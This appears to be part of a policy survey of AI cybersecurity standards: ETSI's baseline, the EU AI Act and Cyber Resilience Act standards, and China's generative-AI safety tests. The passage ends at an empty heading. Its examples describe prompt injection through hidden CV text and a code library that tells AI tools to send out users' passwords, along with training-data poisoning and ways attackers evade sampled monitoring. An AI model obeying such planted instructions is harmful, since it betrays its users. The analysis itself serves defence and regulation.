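Suppose the retailer from the earlier example rents its language model from a model company. The retailer writes the chatbot's instructions, connects the chatbot to the order database and runs it on its own website. The model company is a Developer. The retailer is both a Developer, because it created a system, and the System Operator. The department that controls the customer records is a Data Custodian, and the customers are End-users.

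The model company must secure its API, for example by limiting how fast a customer can send requests, to make the model harder to copy by querying it. It must test the model before release, document its public training data and provide security updates where possible. If it knows of a threat it cannot resolve, it must tell the retailer, and the retailer must tell its customers. Prompt injection has no known complete fix, so these rules should lead to a warning about it on the retailer's website.

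ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) covers almost exactly this case. It describes four imaginary situations, including a small shop whose chatbot answers product questions and tracks orders, and suggests what the company could do to meet each provision. The table below uses its suggestions for a chatbot to show what evidence the retailer could give an assessor. All six duties are "shall" requirements.

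| Duty of the retailer | Possible evidence | What the standard leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out due diligence on the model company | The model company's proof that it follows the baseline | How much proof is enough |
| Limit the chatbot's permissions | A list of connections and permissions, with a security specialist's view of the harm each could do | Whether the chatbot may issue refunds alone |
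| Re-run evaluations of the model | The retailer's own results, or evaluations by others | Which evaluations to run |
| Test the chatbot before launch | Automated tests of accuracy, performance under load and common attacks | How many attacks to try and how many failures to accept |
| Log system and user actions | Times, session numbers and response times, kept encrypted for a year | Whether to keep what customers wrote |
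| Tell customers before changing the model | A notice a month ahead, with a test version | What to do if the model company gives less notice |

Some of the evidence suggested in the guide is weaker than the standard requires. Operators must re-run evaluations of any released model they intend to use, but in the guide a chatbot company may "consult external evaluations" instead. That is realistic for most small firms, which lack the staff and budget to evaluate a large model. However, reading someone else's results is not the same as re-running the evaluations, so an assessor could reasonably refuse to accept it as evidence.

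The suggestion on logs also has a drawback. ETSI advises against storing full prompts and responses unless the company anonymises them or needs them for troubleshooting. This protects customers' privacy, but after a prompt injection the investigator needs the attacker's exact words, which a list of times and session numbers won't contain.

The retailer's greatest difficulty is that it depends on a much larger company. It must test the chatbot "with support from Developers", but the standard only recommends (with "should") that the model company share its test findings and documentation. Model companies sell to thousands of customers on standard terms, and a shop can rarely negotiate. In the guide's chatbot scenario, a previous model provider refused to cover the requirements in its contract. The retailer's remedy then is to find another supplier, if there is one.

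The retailer has more control over the part it built itself. It can keep every version of the chatbot's instructions and set an alert for changes to the ones that enforce its safety rules. It can also remove abilities, as in one of the guide's examples, where a company switches off a chatbot's e-mail function after attackers abuse it through prompt injection, then explains the change to its staff. Removing a function is crude, but it works whatever wording the attackers use.

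### The documents around the standard

The 74-page guide is much more concrete than the standard. For instance, it suggests fixing critical vulnerabilities in outside software within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and minor ones within 30, though these deadlines are examples, not requirements. The guide's scope excludes how a company can verify that it conforms to each provision.

ETSI leaves conformance assessment to a separate document, TS 104 216. The standard already refers to it as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems, but its latest known status, from a January 2026 notice on wired-gov, is "in development". ETSI's May 2026 magazine article covers the guide and several mappings to other frameworks but does not mention TS 104 216.

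In January 2026, a different ETSI committee, which specialises in testing, published a method for checking AI systems continuously. It is set out in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (ETSI, 2026), numbered TS 104 008. In an ordinary audit, someone interviews staff, reads documents and writes a report within a fixed period. If the company replaces its model a week later, the report describes a system that no longer exists. ETSI (2026) argued in its announcement that such audits no longer suffice for systems that keep changing.

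Under the new method, the company starts by listing the requirements that apply to a system, which may come from laws, standards, customers or its own policies. It turns each requirement into something software can measure and sets a threshold. The software gathers measurements automatically, compares them with the threshold and updates the system's status. When a measurement misses the threshold, the company corrects the fault, and the next measurements show whether the correction worked. The company can do all this itself or bring in an outside assessor or certifier.

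One of ETSI's two worked examples is close to the retailer's case. An invented company, ACME, has an assistant that summarises support tickets and drafts replies, and it must not reveal personal data in its output or logs. Every week and after each new version, ACME scans logs and sampled outputs with one program that finds names and another that finds patterns such as e-mail addresses. In the sample report, the scanners find personal data in 0.3 per cent of the material, and the system passes because the threshold is 0.5 per cent.

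The company chose this precise number itself. The requirement was that no personal data should appear in clear text, but the threshold allows it in one of every 200 outputs or log entries. ETSI explains that zero is impractical because detection tools raise false alarms, and it leaves the company's engineers to document why the remaining risk is acceptable. A poor scanner would also make the system look better, because the leaks it misses are not counted.

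The scanners can also miss attacks, because they sample ordinary traffic and attackers send unusual messages. Someone who finds wording that makes the assistant reveal a customer's address can use it repeatedly, and the average across thousands of harmless replies would hardly move. Continuous measurement is good at catching accidental leaks and gradual change, but to find out what a determined attacker could extract, the company would have to attack its own system and measure the results.

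Neither TS 104 008 nor EN 304 223 lists the other among its references. An auditor could still use the baseline's provisions as the list of requirements in the first step, but someone would then have to find a measurement and a threshold for each one.

### Harm from generative AI

ETSI (2026) announced another companion, TR 104 159, as applying the baseline's principles to generative AI. The finished report, ETSI's *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026), is broader, and none of its chapters follows the 13 principles. It covers prompt injection and loss of confidentiality, but also deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or voices), disinformation, spam, malicious code, invented facts and copyright.

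Much of this lies outside security in the narrow sense, which concerns attacks on an AI system. When someone makes a deepfake of a politician, the system is working normally for its user, so better protection against intruders would not help the politician. A model can also invent facts without any attacker being involved. Copyright disputes usually concern material that a developer took from others.

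The report's remedies also differ from the baseline's. They are detection, enforcement, reporting and removal, applied largely to material that people have already shared online. Social networks and other platforms have to do much of that work, and the baseline gives them no role. ETSI's implementation guide excludes misuse of AI from its scope, but notes that measures such as limits on requests may reduce it.

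These harms are worth writing about, since people who buy or regulate generative AI worry about them at least as much as about stolen models. But the document sets no security requirements, despite its "Securing AI" label. ETSI promised "more prescriptive specifications" for generative AI where necessary, then published a technical report, a type of document in which it does not allow the verb "shall".

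### Can an assessor test a broad baseline?

ETSI argues that a common baseline gives the whole supply chain consistent protection and lowers the cost of compliance. This is plausible, because many AI security failures are fairly ordinary. For example, a company might forget a copy of its data on an old server, or let a chatbot read every customer's orders when it needs only one customer's. Limiting permissions reduces the damage even from attacks nobody foresaw, and a small firm can do it without machine learning expertise.

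Broad wording also stays useful for longer. The experiments of Souly and colleagues would have made a percentage limit on suspect training data obsolete, but ETSI set no such limit. It requires developers to record where public data came from and how they used it, which is as useful now as it was before the experiments. ETSI included this requirement because it reasoned that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

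EN 304 223 is worded so broadly that an assessor often has nothing definite to check. It requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks but doesn't specify which attacks, how many attempts or what rate of failure is tolerable. Depending on how strictly an assessor reads this requirement, almost any chatbot on the market would pass or probably none would. Developers must also take "proportionate" measures to protect confidential model weights and carry out a "thorough" assessment before building, and two competent assessors could disagree about what either word requires. The standard has no normative references, which are documents a company must apply to conform, so no test method is binding. The conformance specification won't be binding either unless ETSI revises the standard or a buyer insists on it.

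Defenders of the baseline can answer that this criticism applies to only part of the text. An assessor can see whether a company has published a vulnerability policy, keeps an inventory and has tested its recovery plan, and can check a model file's hash against the published one. Defenders can also argue that test details belong in companion specifications, which ETSI can revise without going back to more than 30 national bodies. ETSI also acknowledges in one provision that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" whatever controls a company applies.

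These are fair answers, but the provisions that an assessor can check today are mostly ones that would suit any software. It is less clear how to check the provisions on attacks against the model, which were the reason for writing a separate standard for AI. In TS 104 008, ETSI's testing committee likewise calls high-level requirements "often abstract" and hard to turn into measurable attributes. Until TS 104 216 appears, a company's claim to follow EN 304 223 is good evidence that it is organised but weak evidence that its chatbot will resist an attack. The standard is probably most useful now as a shared list of questions for buyers and suppliers to work through before they sign a contract.

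### Use since publication

There is little evidence so far that companies use the standard. National standards bodies had to adopt it, so the Estonian and Slovenian editions aren't evidence of demand. ETSI has mapped the standard's requirements to an AI security profile from NIST and to Singapore's guidelines, which would help a company that already follows either one. ETSI's article, published five months after adoption, names no company that has applied the standard and no customer that has asked for it. The plan to align the British code with the standard is the clearest sign of its influence on another document.

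Continuous auditing has attracted some interest among software testers. In its account of its 2026 testing conference, ETSI (2026) described a shift from "more automation" to "better evidence" and linked it to TS 104 008, but did not mention any system under continuous audit.

The programme for ETSI's October 2026 security conference lists a talk by the committee's chair, *EN 304 223* (Cadzow, 2026), on the standard as a baseline for agentic AI. The standard does not mention agents, but its provision on permissions applies to them. According to the guide, this provision matters because an agent's actions "are not fully predictable, and can be coerced by an attacker". A company can follow it by giving its agent fewer permissions. If the agent needs broad permissions to do its job, the standard requires a risk assessment but sets no limit on them.

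## The EU AI Act and the cybersecurity standards written to support it

Few companies have a pressing reason to follow ETSI's voluntary baseline. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) gives them a stronger reason to want a standard. It requires the makers of some AI systems to secure them, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but does not specify the technical measures. Makers who must prove that their systems are secure enough will want a standard that defines the security required.

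Since 1985, EU lawmakers have written only the "essential requirements" for products and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission described the steps in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised standards bodies: ETSI, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology). They write the standard, and the Commission assesses it. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of compliance begins only then. Member states and the European Parliament can still object afterwards.

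### What Articles 15 and 55 require

The AI Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to "high-risk" ones. These include systems for recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The retailer's support chatbot isn't high-risk, but a tool that screens job applications is.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it throughout its life. The system must resist outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must take measures against:

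- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which means tampering with ready-made components used in training;
- inputs designed to make the model err;
- attacks on confidentiality;
- flaws in the model.

Suppose an applicant adds a line in white text to a CV, telling the screening tool to rank that CV first. The provider has to address this under Article 15, which covers outsiders' attempts to change a system's output, although it doesn't mention prompt injection by name. The law doesn't set an acceptable failure rate, so if the trick works once in 10,000 attempts, the provider may think the protection is appropriate and a rejected candidate may disagree.

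Article 55 covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, when they pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if the Commission designates it. The developer must evaluate the model with standardised protocols, including tests in which people attack it to find weaknesses. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

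Like ETSI's broad provisions, such open words will outlast particular attacks, but somebody still has to decide what they mean for a particular system.

### How the wording reaches the standards writers

The Commission's request of May 2023 described the cybersecurity standard to JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, in much the same vague terms as the draft law. JTC 21 has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matches the final Act. It covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, but not Article 55.

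Until a harmonised standard exists, developers of general-purpose models can rely on a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with Article 55. Hallensleben (2025), who then chaired JTC 21, compared the two routes in *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context*. National standards bodies decide on the standards, which apply to finished systems late in the supply chain, while the European Commission's AI Office decides on the code, which applies earlier, to the models on which others build. He expected a request for standards based on the code in the second half of 2025, but the requests the Commission described in February 2026 concerned only high-risk systems.

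Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and they explain the law but do not write the standards. When a draft is ready, the Commission checks it against criteria agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The text must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product rather than the competence or resources of the company. A draft that merely repeated "appropriate level of cybersecurity" would fail. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts against these criteria. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

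The Commission can reject a standard but cannot rewrite its technical content. The committee therefore gets the first say on how many successful attacks on a recruitment tool are acceptable, which is partly a question of fairness to applicants. If the committee fails to deliver, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. In February 2026 it had no plan to do so, though it was considering guidance to cover the delay.

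### The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282

"prEN" marks a European Standard that is still in draft. The draft covers the AI-specific part of Article 15's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. JTC 21's cybersecurity working group cooperates with ETSI, ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) and JTC 13, the CEN-CENELEC committee for cybersecurity in general.

Outsiders cannot read the draft standard. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) draws on the drafts of January 2026, but confidentiality rules prevented it from citing clauses. It describes the draft's publicly known scope and infers from the Act what any standard for Article 15 would have to contain. Its account is therefore a well-informed prediction, and the drafters may still change the text.

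Their main prediction is that a standard for AI systems that use tools will have to deal with permissions in the system's architecture, outside the generative model. In the recruitment example, the database could enforce such a permission by blocking access to applications for other vacancies. An instruction telling the model not to look at them is weaker, because hidden text in a CV could override it. Nannini and colleagues also report that the draft identifies open-ended code execution, where an AI system can run whatever code it writes, as a risk.

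The draft may already be out of date on attacks against AI agents. A systematic survey of these attacks and a list of the ten main risks of agents by the software security group OWASP appeared after the drafting cycle, and according to Nannini and colleagues, the working documents did not yet reflect either. JTC 21 can add this material after the public enquiry, the stage at which anyone may comment through a national standards body, but large additions then would cause delay.

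In early 2026, prEN 18282 had not reached the enquiry stage. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the delayed AI standards in the last quarter of the year. To save time, they agreed that six of the most delayed drafts could skip the usual final vote and be published after a positive enquiry vote.

Europe needs a second standard even though ETSI's EN 304 223 is finished and deals with many of the same attacks. One reason is that a standard becomes "harmonised" only if a body writes it in response to a Commission request, and the Commission sent its AI request to CEN and CENELEC. EN 304 223 also fits the Commission's criteria badly. The criteria require product properties and reproducible tests, but many of ETSI's provisions concern the organisation, and none comes with a binding test method.

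The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. It ruled the standard unsuitable, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective. The AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while a company applying ISO/IEC 42001 starts from its own objectives. A provider can still use EN 304 223 as part of its evidence for Article 15, but it would have to show compliance without the presumption of conformity.

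### The first AI standard in the Official Journal

On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced its first citation of a standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management systems, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers of high-risk systems who implement the standard gain a presumption of conformity with Article 17. This presumption does not cover Article 15, which includes the Act's cybersecurity requirements, so a provider with exemplary procedures for design, testing and incident reporting must still show by other means that its product withstands attack.

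The citation came almost 41 months after the Commission's first request. This figure overstates the delay somewhat, because the Act became law only in 2024 and the Commission then replaced the request. But the programme has also fallen behind its own timetable. In May 2025 Hallensleben expected most drafts to go to enquiry from the third quarter of that year and to reach mature content by early 2026. EN 18286 completed its enquiry in January 2026, when the other main drafts, including the one on cybersecurity, were still working documents.

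EN 18286 was cited about nine months after its enquiry closed. If the cybersecurity standard takes as long, its enquiry has to close by early March 2027 for the standard to be cited before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. An enquiry lasts about three months, so it would have to open by about the second week of December 2026. Skipping the final vote may save some weeks, but a critical review by the Commission could use them up. A security standard with test methods is also harder to write than one about procedures.

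### New dates for the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the amending regulation, 2026/1744, became applicable on 27 July 2026. The regulation's stated reason for the delay was to allow time for harmonised standards and other support measures.

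| Duty | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55: general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 15: high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15: AI as a safety component in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must write the AI requirements for it into the rules under the EU's Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

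There is a fair case for the delay, because without a standard each provider would have had to work out alone what Article 15 means and defend its reading to the authorities. Large companies can pay for that, but most ten-person firms can't. The drawback is that the Act covers systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the new date. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 and leaves its design alone may never have to meet Article 15. The episode also shows how much influence the drafting committees have gained, since lawmakers moved their date after the committees missed it.

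### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, with or without AI. It requires manufacturers to design these products securely, handle vulnerabilities and supply updates. It takes full effect on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses.

The Cyber Resilience Act's standards programme began later than the one for AI and has moved faster. The Commission requested the standards in February 2025, this time from ETSI as well as CEN and CENELEC. According to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the first was published on 18 November 2026, 21 months later, and more than 30 others are in preparation. The new standard, in the EN 40000 series, sets out general principles for managing a product's security from design to decommissioning. It gives no presumption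 of conformity until it is cited in the Official Journal, and the Commission's notice does not mention a citation.

The more detailed standards cover particular kinds of product. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) describes 17 final drafts that ETSI released in August 2026 for products such as browsers, routers, firewalls and connected toys. Comment periods closed between mid-September and mid-November, and ETSI expected to finish in December. The drafts set minimum security features, and several require secure default settings and a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Committees can write such requirements fairly quickly because the industry has decades of practice with passwords, encryption and updates. JTC 21 has no comparable practice to draw on for attacks on models.

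Under Article 12 of the CRA, a product that is also a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the CRA's essential requirements and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires. A provider may therefore be able to comply with that part of Article 15 through the CRA before prEN 18282 is ready. It would still have to deal with data poisoning and manipulated inputs, which the CRA's general standard was not written to address.

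### An AI coding tool under both laws

A company might sell a coding tool that programmers install on their computers. When a programmer describes a task, the tool sends the request to the company's cloud service, where a language model writes the code. The tool then runs tests, corrects mistakes and saves the result in the customer's code repository.

The installed program is a software product, so the CRA applies to it. The CRA also applies to the cloud service, because the tool cannot work without it and the law covers remote processing that supports a product's functions. The company has to assess the security risks of both, handle vulnerability reports and provide updates. It can use the new general standard, but none of ETSI's 17 product drafts covers programming tools.

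Under the AI Act, Nannini and colleagues place coding agents in the group that has transparency duties under Article 50, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI. Article 15 doesn't apply, because writing code is not a high-risk use. It would apply if the provider added a feature that scores programmers for their managers, because evaluating workers is on the high-risk list. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable, without excluding high-risk uses, counts as intending them. The provider should therefore state in its instructions that customers may not use the tool to assess staff.

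The CRA can also apply to products that contain code the tool wrote. If a customer uses the tool to write software for a connected door lock, the lock's manufacturer is responsible for its security, regardless of who or what wrote the code.

| Part or use of the tool | Law | Most relevant standard | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed program and its cloud service | CRA | General principles, EN 40000 series | Published |
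| Scores for programmers' work | AI Act, Article 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Code written for a door lock | CRA, through the lock's maker | ETSI's standard on smart home security | Draft, after comments |

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a public code library, telling any AI tool that reads it to copy the user's passwords to an outside server. The coding tool reads the library while working on a task and can run commands on the user's computer. prEN 18282 reportedly flags the danger of open-ended code execution, but the company has no duty to consider that standard as long as its tool is not high-risk. The CRA does apply, so the company must cover such attacks in its risk assessment, but the only CRA standard published so far contains general principles for all products. The company can limit the damage with ordinary measures, such as running the tool in an isolated environment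 that holds no passwords, but it has no harmonised standard for judging whether those measures are enough.

### Who may see the drafts

On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, responded to the secrecy of the drafting by asking the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Although she addressed the Commission, her request was aimed at the organisations that write the standards.

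The case began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying. The group argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting, and that harmonised standards are part of EU law and should meet the same openness requirements. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to make consultants disclose their clients. It could cite two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in 2016 and found an overriding public interest in access to them in 2024.

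In February 2026 the European Commission replied that the 2024 judgment covers only standards it has already cited. It said that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. It also rejected holding the committee to the conflict-of-interest rules that bind its own expert groups, arguing that they would exclude the companies that build AI systems, whose expertise the committee needs.

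The Commission attached an answer from CEN and CENELEC, who cited their internal rules that working documents should not leave the bodies involved. They also listed what is open to the public: the enquiry on each finished draft, a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

The Commission is right that a security standard needs engineers from the companies that build the systems, and some of them may speak more freely in private. Some of its other arguments are weaker. It told the complainants that it does not receive the minutes directly, but noted in a footnote to its reply that several of its officials can open JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' platform. To show that industry does not dominate, it cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The survey results are on the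 same closed platform, and the Commission did not explain in its reply whether "independents" include consultants working for industry, one of the complainants' main concerns.

Because the drafts are secret, a researcher who discovers a new attack cannot check whether prEN 18282 covers it until the enquiry opens, when the drafters will be under most pressure to finish. Providers also cannot prepare for requirements they are not allowed to read. Publishing the drafts would help with both problems and need not reveal who said what in a meeting, so the Commission could grant that part of the complaint without driving industry experts away.

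It is unclear whether the Commission could force the standards bodies, which are private organisations, to be more open. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, asked the Commission what legal instruments it has for requiring this. The answer may change, because the Commission has proposed replacing the regulation that governs European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

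### The action plan on cybersecurity and AI

In July 2026 the European Commission presented its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* to address the security problems raised by advanced AI. The plan aims to promote the safe use of advanced AI, strengthen Europe's cyber defences and build up European AI for cybersecurity. The Commission will expand its capacity to evaluate models before they go on the EU market. With ENISA, it will write a blueprint for secure access to advanced AI systems for cybersecurity purposes. It also plans a secure platform where hospitals, banks, energy companies and other critical organisations can test AI.

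Much of the plan concerns attackers and defenders who use AI, and the Commission's summary does not mention standards. The plan still increases the need for them, because it relies on the AI Act and the CRA for its legal force. Evaluating models before release also requires agreed methods. Article 55 already refers to "standardised protocols", but the standardisation request does not cover that article.

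### Legal demand in Britain, the United States and South Korea

Britain has no general AI statute, and its Code of Practice on AI cyber security is voluntary. Data protection law requires appropriate security for personal data, including data inside AI systems, without naming a standard. British rules for internet-connected consumer devices, in force since April 2024, ban universal default passwords, among other things, and treat a manufacturer as compliant if it meets specified provisions of ETSI's baseline standard, EN 303 645. Parliament could use the same method to give legal force to EN 304 223.

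The United States has no federal law that sets security requirements for AI systems in general. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and how they take account of national and international standards, but it lets them choose the standards. Under a Texas law that took effect on the same day, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. But the Texas law mainly bans certain harmful uses of AI, so this defence creates little demand for security standards.

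South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and monitor safety incidents. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care and hiring, need a risk management plan. These duties are binding. The Act names no security standard, though the South Korean government is among the sponsors of X.2211, the ITU's draft on security requirements for AI systems.

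## China's security requirements for generative AI services

China has tied a technical document to binding rules more closely than South Korea or the EU has so far. Since February 2024, companies have been able to use its sample sizes and pass marks to judge whether a generative AI service is fit to launch to the Chinese public.

### From the regulation to the test

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect that August. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. They exempt companies that develop such systems but don't offer them to the public there. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to subvert state power, according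 to the law firm Sidley's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

Under Article 17, providers must also carry out a security assessment and file their service with the authorities if it has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", meaning roughly that it could sway opinion or move people to act together. China already had a filing system for algorithms, which has covered recommendation algorithms with the same attributes since March 2022, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview of Chinese AI rules by three lawyers.

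The Interim Measures don't explain how to do the assessment. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set out a method in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a committee document that ranks below a national standard. A provider checked itself against each provision, or hired an outside assessor, and submitted the report when it filed. For a self-assessment, at least three responsible people had to sign, including the company's legal representative. A provider that missed a requirement could argue that another safeguard had the same effect, or describe how it planned to comply.

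The document became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the government issued on 25 April 2025 and put into force on 1 November. The text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is available in English from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The "/T" marks the standard as recommended, so it is formally voluntary. But according to its introduction, it supports filing, registration and testing, and according to its scope, regulators can use it as a reference. A provider that ignored it would have to satisfy officials in some other way.

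The drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

They also changed the 2024 text, adding regular checks for backdoors and rules for models that run on a user's device. They removed an assessment of whether the supply of chips and software was secure, and a paragraph telling providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help to make biological weapons. They moved most of the numerical thresholds from the requirements to an appendix marked "for reference".

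### Filings and registrations in 2026

A provider of a covered service files with the national regulator. An application that directly calls a model already on file, for example through an API, needs only to register with the regulator's local office. The retailer from the earlier example might open its chatbot to Chinese customers, using a filed model from a Chinese company. Officials probably would not think a chatbot about orders and returns could influence public opinion, but if they did, the retailer could register it rather than file. It would then have to show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's page.

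| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first row comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the second from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The October totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 133 services filed in September and October included three that run on mobile phones and one that imitates human interaction, a category for which China issued separate measures in 2026.

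Registrations more than doubled in ten months while filings grew by two-thirds, so companies building on other firms' models now account for much of the growth. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that the totals count neither models nor companies. The regulator's notice gives no figure for rejected applications, so the totals cannot show how hard the assessment is to pass.

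### What a provider has to do

The provider first checks its sources of training data, which can be websites, data suppliers or public datasets. It samples each source's content before collecting from it, and must not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then repeats the check on the data it has collected. The provider must also use several sources for each language and medium, and combine foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard doesn't give a ratio.

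The provider must support this with a licence for open datasets, a contract for purchased data and a collection record for data it gathered itself. It may not collect data from websites that forbid it. To train on its old customer conversations, the retailer would need the customers' authorisation and, where the conversations contain personal information, their consent.

The provider then filters all the data using a keyword list, classification models and human reviewers, and checks the result by sampling. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly.

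After training, the provider must test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and refresh the bank monthly. The questions cover 31 types of risk, with at least 50 questions for each of the 17 types in the two groups on political and discriminatory content and at least 20 for each of the other 14. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks. The provider must test the model's raw answers, before any separate filter changes them.

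Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, measure refusal. One contains questions the model should decline, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. Without the second bank, a provider could get a perfect safety score with a model that refuses everything.

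| What the provider checks | Sample | Pass mark | Status in GB/T 45654 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Size left open | No more than 5% bad content | Requirement |
| Filtered data, by hand | 4,000 items per medium | At least 96% acceptable | Reference method |
| Filtered data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | Reference method |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | Pass mark is a requirement; sample size is a reference method |
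| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | Reference method |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused | Reference method |

### What a pass shows about the failure rate

In the test of the model's answers, the provider draws 1,000 questions and the model may fail on up to 100. If it fails on exactly 100, the observed failure rate is 10 per cent, but another 1,000 questions would give a slightly different result. The standard error measures this variation. It is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the failure rate and *n* the number of questions. Here it is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) = 0.0095, or about one percentage point. Two standard errors on either side give a range of roughly 8 to 12 per cent, and a range calculated this way contains the true rate about 95 times in 100.

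The same arithmetic gives the chance that a model passes, for any true failure rate:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 8% | 99% |
| 9% | 88% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 11% | 17% |
| 12% | 3% |

These figures assume independent draws from a very large bank. If the bank has only 2,000 questions, the sample is half of it, and the result is even closer to the rate for the whole bank. The test therefore measures the average failure rate well, and it will rarely pass a model that fails 12 per cent of the time. But the standard doesn't limit the number of attempts, so a provider whose model fails 11 per cent of the time could try again. With four independent draws, it would have a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once.

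The standard sets no pass mark for each type of risk, so a good average can hide failure on one type. Infringement of privacy, for example, needs only 20 questions. In a bank of 2,000, about ten of those would end up in the sample. A model that leaked private information in reply to all ten would use up only a tenth of its permitted failures. Even a perfect score would prove little, since a model that fails a quarter of the time would still get all ten right about once in 18 tests.

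The training data check has a similar weakness against an attacker. A hand-checked sample of 4,000 items passes with 160 bad ones, which puts the true share of bad items between about 3.4 and 4.6 per cent, however large the whole collection is. But for their largest model, Souly and colleagues hid 250 poisoned documents among the equivalent of about 155 million. A random sample of 4,000 documents from such a collection would include a poisoned one only about once in 155 attempts. Even then, the reviewer might well let it through, because gibberish after a trigger phrase isn't on the list of 31 risks.

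### Forbidden content and attacks under one word

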